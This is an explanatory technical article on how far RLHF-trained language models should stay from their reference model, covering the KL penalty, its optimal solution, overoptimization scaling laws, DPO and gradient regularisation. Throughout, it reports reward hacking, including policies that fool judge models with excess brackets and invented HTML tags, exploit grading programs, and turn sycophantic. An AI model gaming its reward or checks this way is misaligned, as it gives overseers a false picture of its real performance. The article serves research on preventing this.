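# How Close Should Aligned Language Models Stay to Their Pretrained Distribution?

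## What a reference model is and how the KL penalty works

A reference model is a copy of a language model, usually frozen, that developers use to measure how much another copy changes during training. Reference models are used mostly in alignment training, which turns a general text predictor into an assistant that people would want to use. The training algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well on some measure of quality, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference. The penalty is there because the measure of quality is never perfect, and unrestrained training on an imperfect measure tends to produce text that scores well but reads badly. However, the penalty also preserves habits from the reference's earlier training, including some that alignment training is supposed to remove. How close a model should stay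 to its reference, and which model should serve as the reference, depends on how these two effects balance.

### From text prediction to RLHF

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a huge collection of web pages, books and code, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In Lambert's example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completed the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a model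 with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

A base model's pretrained prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses. Later training starts from these probabilities and adjusts them.

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the base model on example responses. SFT teaches the model to answer in the expected format, but good examples are expensive, and many qualities are easier to judge than to demonstrate. Most people can say which of two poems is better without being able to write either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgments. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a number *r*(*x*, *y*), and a logistic function of the difference between two responses' numbers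 gives the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability toward responses with higher scores.

InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made these three steps standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training recipes now use many more stages and far more data. Some newer stages replace the reward model with a rule that checks a mathematical answer, or with another language model acting as judge.

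Any such score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that don't serve the real goal or that harm it. For instance, a reward model that slightly overrates long responses will produce a long-winded policy, and one that overrates agreement will produce a sycophantic policy.

### Measuring distance from the reference

Suppose a user asks about something that many people get wrong, and only three responses are possible. The first repeats the misconception, as a lot of web text does. It is a bad habit from pretraining, and the reference model gives it a probability of 0.70. The second is a good answer that corrects the misconception, with a probability of 0.299. The third is an exploit, a response with little real value that the reward model happens to score highly, with a probability of 0.001. The proxy rewards are 0 for the habit,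 1 for the good answer and 3 for the exploit. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that matters in practice, where the habit is common, the exploit is rare, and the exploit gets the highest proxy reward.

The standard measure of how far a policy π has moved from a reference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

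The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes each response than the reference does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is log(1/0.299), or about 1.2 nats, for a policy that always gives the good answer, and log(1/0.001), or about 6.9 nats, for one that always gives the exploit.

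KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance, and the order of the two distributions matters. The formula above averages over the policy's own responses, so it heavily penalizes producing text that is rare under the reference and only moderately penalizes abandoning text that is common there. With the order swapped, the average runs over the reference's responses. A policy that never repeats the misconception then has infinite divergence, because it gives zero probability to something the reference produces 70% of the time, while the exploit adds almost nothing to the sum. Researchers call KL(policy‖reference) the reverse KL and KL(reference‖policy) the forward KL. In RLHF, an unqualified "KL penalty" means the reverse KL.

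### The objective, and where it came from

Training with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected proxy reward. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat of divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The usual reference is the SFT model, and the policy starts as a copy of it, which means that the penalty begins at zero and grows as training proceeds. Nobody has to sum over all possible responses to compute it. The algorithm samples a response from the policy, runs it through both models, and subtracts β times the difference in log-probability from that response's reward. Lambert describes this as the most popular form of regularisation, in use in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

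The idea predates chatbots. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying near some prior behaviour. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze a copy as the prior, and used reinforcement learning to reward another copy for following rules of composition. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch, and after training almost none did. A comparison model trained on the rules alone drifted until its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the prior, close to what picking at random from the 38 available actions would give. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, the network could hack the reward by writing long chains of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add penalties by hand.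 Even then it favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, partly because carbon was already very likely under the prior.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. For summarization, they set β to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For two tasks that involved continuing a story in a given style, they adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target, 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for vivid description. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it keeps some randomness in the output, it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and in the style tasks it helps keep the text coherent, since the labellers judged only style. When they removed the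 penalty in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the model produced strings of repeated words like "easily easily easily".

In the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while training still held the model near natural language. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which labellers had instructions to rate lowest. Staying close to the reference kept the text fluent, but the reward alone determined what it was about.

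### What the objective is aiming at

The objective has an exact solution, and most of what theory has to say about reference models follows from it. The derivation is short. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a compact version with a Lagrange multiplier. Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. The task is to choose probabilities π(*y*) that sum to one and maximise

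$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Add a multiplier λ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to each π(*y*), and set the result to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for log π(*y*) gives the reference log-probability plus *r*(*y*)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiate, and choose the constant so that the probabilities sum to one:

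$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

So the optimal policy reweights the reference model, multiplying each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. At this optimum, the reward minus the penalty is the same for every response, because a high-scoring response gains probability until its own penalty offsets its advantage in reward.

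Substituting the solution back into the objective yields a second useful fact, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Since log *Z* does not depend on the policy, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence to π\*. This makes π\* the unique solution, and any other policy's penalised reward is lower by β times its KL divergence from π\*.

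Real training only approaches this target. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable reward in their sentiment test by reweighting samples from the reference, and found that their trained model still fell significantly short of it after two million training episodes. Longer training closed most of the gap. The formula is still the right place to start, because it separates the objective's optimum from what a particular algorithm reaches. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same formula and introduces DPO, a way to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

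### The reference as a Bayesian prior

Bayes' rule also multiplies a starting distribution by a factor for each possibility and then normalises. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference as the prior, exp(*r*/β) as the evidence that the reward supplies about each response, and π\* as the posterior. To make the match exact, they introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether a response is "optimal" and set the probability of "yes" to the exponential of the reward, which works when rewards are never positive. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior at β = 1 is the reference's distribution over texts, conditional on their being inoffensive. Training then amounts to variational inference, a standard method for approximating a posterior with a model that one can sample from.

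Korbak and colleagues argue that, without a penalty, maximising expected reward puts all probability on the single highest-scoring response, or spreads it among several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward were perfect and the algorithm explored every possible text. A language model that can say only one thing is a poor language model however good that thing is, so they conclude that plain reward maximisation is the wrong way to frame the problem and that the penalty is part of the goal itself.

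This reading gives a persuasive reason to include some reference, but Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance on settings such as which reference to use or the value of β. They also concede that it does not yet explain why reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence in Anthropic's RLHF experiments. Calling the reference a prior is also a problem, because a Bayesian prior is supposed to express what one believes before seeing the evidence, while a pretrained model's probabilities express how often people write things. If 70% of the text on some subject repeats a misconception, 0.70 is a fair estimate of the probability that the next web page will repeat it, but a bad estimate of how often an assistant should. Bayes' rule will combine that probability with the reward correctly, but it cannot correct the probability itself.

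### When the good answer overtakes the habit

The three-response example applies the formula to such a prior. Each share in the table is the response's reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by the sum of these products over all three responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Optimal share, β = 4 | Optimal share, β = 1 | Optimal share, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
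| Bad habit | 0.70 | 0 | 64% | 46% | 0.4% |
| Good answer | 0.299 | 1 | 35% | 53% | 9% |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 3 | 0.2% | 1% | 91% |
| *KL from reference (nats)* | | | *0.007* | *0.14* | *6.0* |

At β = 4, the penalty keeps the exploit negligible, but the policy has hardly changed and still repeats the misconception nearly two-thirds of the time. At β = 0.25, the policy no longer repeats the misconception, but it mostly produces the exploit. The good answer is the most common one only at intermediate values of β.

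The boundaries are easy to work out. In the ratio of two responses' optimal probabilities *Z* cancels, which leaves the relation that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use as their main tool:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

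Let *y*₁ be the good answer and *y*₂ the habit. The good answer becomes the more probable of the two when the right-hand side is positive, that is, when

$$r(\text{good}) - r(\text{habit}) > \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{habit})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{good})}$$

An answer becomes more likely than one the reference model prefers when its reward advantage exceeds β times the log of the reference odds against it. The reference odds of the habit over the good answer are 0.70 to 0.299, whose log is about 0.85. The good answer's reward is higher by 1, so it becomes more likely than the habit once β falls below about 1.18. By the same rule, the exploit becomes more likely than the habit when β falls below about 0.46, and more likely than the good answer when β falls below about 0.35.

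These conditions depend only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward. (Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to a variance of 1 on the reference's samples.) The exponential also makes the result very sensitive to reward differences when β is small. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that at β = 0.001, a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two equally likely responses makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as probable at the optimum. If two responses have equal rewards, the last term vanishes and they keep their reference odds whatever β is. So if the habit and the good answer get the same reward, weakening the penalty will not change their 70 to 30 odds.

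The direction of the divergence also matters. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty leads to a different optimum, β π_ref(*y*)/(Λ − *r*(*y*)), where the constant Λ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three responses at β = 1, this formula gives the exploit a probability of about 62%, compared with 1% under the usual reverse KL penalty. The forward KL averages over the reference's responses, and the exploit is only one in a thousand of those, so moving probability onto it raises the penalty almost entirely because the other two responses lose probability. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a flexible model's diversity depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Many textbooks call reverse KL "mode-seeking", because it settles on one peak of a distribution, and forward KL "mass-covering", but the paper warns against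 applying these labels to KL-penalised training. The labels describe what happens when a model is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks.

Under the usual penalty, then, the log of the reference odds holds back both the exploit and the good answer. The penalty doesn't account for why a response is rare. It suppresses the exploit more strongly only because the exploit is rarer, and this protection weakens as the proxy's error grows. Tuning β can take advantage of the difference in rarity up to a point. In this example, the good answer's share peaks at about 67%, near β = 0.51, with 22% still going to the habit and 11% to the exploit.

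A different reference does better. Suppose SFT on well-chosen examples had moved the reference to 0.30 for the habit and 0.699 for the good answer, and left the exploit at 0.001. At β = 1, the optimal policy would give the good answer about 86% of the time and the exploit less than 1%. No value of β can produce that combination from the original reference.

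## How much the KL penalty reduces reward hacking

The usual argument for a KL penalty relies on the claim that reward models are most accurate on responses like the ones they were trained on. Those responses normally come from the reference model, so a policy that stays close to it should run into fewer of the reward model's mistakes. Experiments since 2022 have mostly supported the claim about reward models, but results for the penalty itself are more mixed. It prevented a collapse in some cases and only reduced accuracy in others.

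### Why a reward model's accuracy falls

In standard RLHF, the reward model learns from pairs of responses that the SFT model wrote. A response the SFT model gives once in a thousand tries appears in about two of every thousand pairs. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on common responses, and the score of a rare one is an extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example: if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after the extra length has stopped helping.

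*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that even unlimited comparisons between the SFT model's responses would not fully solve this problem. A reward model has limited capacity, so it cannot match human preferences on all responses, and fitting it to the SFT model's responses makes it accurate on those but less accurate on others. Once the policy has moved away from the SFT model, different parameters for the same reward model would generally predict preferences between the policy's responses better.

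A toy problem illustrates this. The policy picks points on a bumpy two-dimensional reward surface, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs of points well at first but less well as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. The researchers then refitted the reward model to its original comparisons, giving more weight to those that resembled the policy's current output. This restored the model's accuracy near the points the policy was picking, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible point.

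Ordinary noise in the reward model is a milder problem. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. Choosing responses with a high proxy reward then selects partly for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues show that each unit of proxy reward above the average brings, in expectation, this much true reward:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

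If the two variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is real. The real gain never becomes a loss, so something else must explain why the true reward sometimes falls while the proxy keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution.

### How true reward changes with distance

Researchers call this fall in true reward overoptimization. Measuring it takes very many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a model. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

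They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in all but one set of runs. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-*n* has a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* from the starting policy, or about 6 nats for 1,000 samples. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, and *a* and *b* for constants fitted separately to each method, the gold score followed these curves:

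$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Both curves start at zero, the score of the starting policy, then rise to a peak and fall. The formulas put the peak at *d* = *a*/2*b* for best-of-*n* and at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-*n* returns to the starting score at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at *e*² (about 7.4) times. Beyond that point the policy is worse than the starting policy, although its proxy reward is still rising.

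Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000 samples, at a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Larger reward models had smaller values of *b*, which puts the peak at a higher KL divergence. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. How far a policy could safely move therefore seemed to depend more on the reward model than on the policy, but the evidence is limited because only two policy sizes were tested.

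No particular amount of KL divergence is safe in general. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, and some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy reward or the true reward.

### Whether the penalty does more than early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of runs, with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They found no measurable difference in gold score between runs with and without the penalty at the same KL divergence, which suggests that the penalty didn't steer the policy toward better responses. It only made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, and they described its effect on the gold score as "akin to early stopping".

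The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. This is expected, because the exact solution π\* maximises the proxy reward minus the KL penalty, so no policy at the same divergence can have a higher proxy reward. That maximum includes any reward that comes from the proxy's mistakes.

This was one experiment on GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. This slows the drift from the starting policy too, and for reasons they did not know, it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

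Even if the KL penalty is only a form of early stopping, it could still be convenient, because nobody has to decide when to stop training. But choosing a β that stops the policy near its peak quality requires the same independent measure of quality that early stopping would.

Later work on summarization supports the same conclusion. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried a range of β values on a 1-billion-parameter model. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction, because it penalizes every deviation alike. Its own method, SignCert-PO, holds back only updates for which the reward model appears unreliable, and reached the highest peak gold score at a moderate KL divergence. In a 2025 study by Ackermann and colleagues,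 tuning β also improved the PPO baseline, but no value matched their reweighted reward model, which they combined with a moving reference.

Developers can also keep the reward model accurate by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that covering the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by *b* *d* log *k*. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gold score. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. Still, it suggests that much of the loss from overoptimization comes from using an outdated reward model, which a KL penalty does not fix.

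### The same pattern in DPO

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model. They also tested IPO and SLiC, which train on the same kind of preference pairs with different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

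For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. When β was small, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference at a given β and began to overoptimize almost at once. IPO stayed closer to the reference than the other two methods, and its largest model showed little or no overoptimization. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the results are stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than that Gao's exact formula is correct.

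This happens because a set of comparisons determines little about the policy. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives each response an implicit reward of β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant, and DPO fits this reward to people's choices. The loss depends only on the difference in implicit reward between the two responses in each pair. Suppose there are three possible responses, the reference gives the first two equal probability, and one person preferred the first to the second while another preferred the second. The loss is then the same for a policy that splits all its probability evenly between those two as for one that gives nearly all of it to the third, which nobody rated, and splits the rest evenly between the first two. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto sequences that were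 not in the data.

Rafailov and colleagues found that, with DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs had little or no relation to its win rate, so a developer could not have used the usual training statistics to decide when to stop training. They also found that length explained more of a response's implicit reward at smaller KL divergences. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on simple features of the data, most obviously length. If so, a tight penalty could favour some crude forms of reward hacking.

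### No penalty, a KL penalty and gradient regularisation

In a more recent comparison, the penalty did more to reduce reward hacking, but another method did better. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that reward hacking often occurs on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, if adding a few brackets to a wrong answer makes a judge model score it highly, two nearly identical responses have very different proxy rewards. Their true rewards should be about the same, so the proxy must be wrong about at least one. A policy on a broad plateau, where small changes make little difference to the proxy reward, is less exposed to such errors.

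Gradient regularisation steers training toward such plateaus. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters changes the training loss fastest, and its length measures how steep the slope is. The method penalises the squared length. Computing the effect of that penalty exactly would be expensive, so each update uses an approximation:

1. Sample responses from the policy, score them with the proxy reward and compute the ordinary gradient, *g*₁.
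2. Shift the parameters temporarily by a small multiple ε of *g*₁.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted parameters, using the same responses and scores. Call it *g*₂.
4. Restore the original parameters and update them with the combined gradient *g*₁ + γ(*g*₂ − *g*₁)/ε.

The difference between the two gradients measures how quickly the slope is changing. The update is almost an ordinary one where the slope changes little, but where it changes quickly, the extra term, scaled by γ, pushes the parameters toward regions with a gentler slope. The procedure uses no reference model, so it does not keep the policy close to the pretrained prior. Computing the second gradient adds little to the running time because generating responses takes much longer. In one mathematics experiment, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the second gradient lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

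Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. For AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, they trained a reward model on comparisons by GPT-4.1 Nano and then had GPT-4.1 Nano judge the trained policies against reference answers. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they rewarded both correct answers and correct formatting, and checked correctness with either a rule or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model that could see the right answer. The GSM8K figures below are true accuracies on test problems, whichever reward the model was trained on.

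| Task and model size | Before RL | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm win rate, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
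| GSM8K with rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Regularisation made the largest difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a judge. Without it, training nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. Unregularised models in the judge experiments learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. With the KL penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose to 55.5%, well above where it started, and with gradient regularisation it reached 67.8%. But these figures come from single runs. The smaller model had three runs per method, and the penalty improved its accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

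With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty did not improve accuracy. It left the larger model's accuracy almost unchanged and lowered the smaller one's by about 8 points. A rule that compares the final answer with the right one leaves much less to exploit, so the penalty mostly held back useful learning. The small model still did some reward hacking when trained without regularisation, concentrating on the easy formatting reward at the expense of correct answers. Gradient regularisation reduced this.

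The GSM8K comparison is somewhat unfair to the penalty. The researchers tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for training without regularisation, but apparently not for the penalty. They also kept β at 0.05 without tuning it, and a better value might have narrowed the gap, though they did not tune γ on GSM8K either.

The AlpacaFarm comparison is fairer because Ackermann's team searched for a good β at each model size. They also stopped every run early, including the unregularised ones, based on its win rate during training. The penalty still added between 4 and 9 points, so here it gave a benefit beyond that of early stopping. This conflicts with what Gao and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Ackermann's team made only one update for each batch of responses and so had no equivalent of PPO's built-in limit, which may have given an explicit penalty a larger effect.

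Gradient regularisation could fail when the proxy is wrong over a broad area. For example, if the proxy overrates agreement in nearly every conversation, the method could lead the policy to a plateau where every response scores too high. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not see it in their experiments. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

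Improving the reward with a larger judge was an alternative to regularisation. On GSM8K, the smaller model did about as well with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no regularisation as with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and gradient regularisation, and training took about the same time.

### When the penalty is worth its cost

A large enough β stops any hack because it stops the policy from changing at all. A low rate of hacking is therefore weak evidence that the penalty works unless performance also improves. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a clear case on coding tasks where the model could exploit the grading program. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model did so about half the time. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's. The paper's own regulariser brought hacking close to zero and kept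 most of the gain in accuracy.

The penalty can also fail to stop the hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against judge models that scored without reasoning first. By the end of training, every policy hacked its reward severely, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent this. So the penalty's success with one judge on GSM8K doesn't guarantee success with another. There are also proofs that, for some kinds of error, a policy can exploit its reward while staying close to the reference. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a KL penalty did not stop models from hacking and could make their written reasoning less faithful to what they did.

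The penalty's effect also depends on the reference. At the optimum, responses with equal rewards keep the same relative odds as in the reference, so if a checker accepts some wrong answers as well as right ones, the penalty preserves the reference's mix of the two. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) concludes that this helps only if the reference's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one experiment, training favoured the right answers among those the checker accepted. Raising β to 0.3 undid this and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Under other conditions, training ended with a policy that hacked every time, and the reference's mix would have been far better.

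The penalty is therefore most likely to be worth using when the proxy is a learned reward model or a weak judge, when the proxy's worst errors are on responses the reference model rarely produces, and when the reference model is already fairly good. It is least likely to be worth using when a reliable rule checks the answer. Developers have moved in that direction, though not uniformly. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty, while the developers of Kimi K2 kept it.

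The fairest way to test the penalty on a particular model is to compare the penalised policy with the best checkpoint from an unpenalised run, using a quality measure that neither run trained on. Comparing it with the final unpenalised checkpoint can overstate the penalty's benefit, because the quality of the unpenalised policy may have peaked much earlier.

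## How a policy can exploit its reward while staying close to the reference

A small KL divergence limits how often a policy can give responses that are very rare under the reference, but not how much proxy reward those responses earn. It also offers little protection against exploits that the reference already produces fairly often. One theoretical paper proves that when the proxy reward's errors are occasionally enormous, some policies can gain unlimited proxy reward while barely diverging from the reference. Another argues that a model trained to imitate trustworthy people must assign some probability to simple acts those people would never choose, and that reinforcement learning can increase that probability.

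### Rare responses with enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), named after the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. Its results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *t* eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows, as it does for financial returns. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

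Suppose that, under the reference, the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*² for any *t* of at least 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. Consider a policy that copies the reference except that it produces such errors once in 1,000 responses. Each is at least 10,000, which by itself adds 10 to the mean proxy reward. Their average is 20,000, so the actual gain is about 20. The KL divergence is

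$$0.001 \log \frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999 \log \frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-8}} \approx 0.01 \text{ nats}$$

The policy makes these responses 100,000 times more likely, but the logarithm turns that factor into 11.5, and the average then multiplies it by 0.001. Rarer and larger errors are an even better bargain:

| Size of error | Frequency under the reference | Frequency under the policy | Gain in mean proxy reward | KL (nats) |
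|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | about 20 | 0.6 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 20 | 0.01 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 20 | 0.00015 |

The general proof follows the same pattern. The policy exceeds a threshold *t* with probability *c*/*t*, which adds at least about *c* to the mean reward. Its KL divergence from the reference is at most about *c*/*t* times the log of one over the reference's probability of exceeding *t*. With a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than any multiple of *t*, so the KL divergence goes to zero as *t* rises. Since *c* can be any number, a policy can raise the mean reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily small.

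Another theorem extends this from distributions of rewards to language models. The policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by one factor if its reward is above the threshold and by another if it is below, so the KL divergence is no larger than the change in rewards requires. A language model can in principle produce any such distribution, because it generates a response one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

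If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence must have nearly the same mean true reward as the reference. The proxy reward can therefore go to infinity while the policy is no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Raising β does not help when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. The highest penalised reward any policy can reach is β log *Z*, where *Z* is the average of exp(*r*/β) under the reference policy. With such a reward, *Z* is infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum and the formula for the optimal policy no longer applies.

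### What changes when the errors are light-tailed

With a standard normal error, 0.01 nats buys very little. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that if the reward's tails under the reference are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

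If σ² = 1, this bound limits the gain from the error alone to 0.14 at a KL of 0.01 nats, and a gain of 20 would need at least 200 nats. The bound holds for any training algorithm, and it helps explain the square-root relation between reward and KL in Anthropic's experiments, which Korbak and colleagues had left unexplained. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the bound with an exact result for the optimal policy. By the formula for π\*, the reward equals β log(π\*/π_ref) plus a constant, so its average under π\* exceeds its average under π_ref by β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL.

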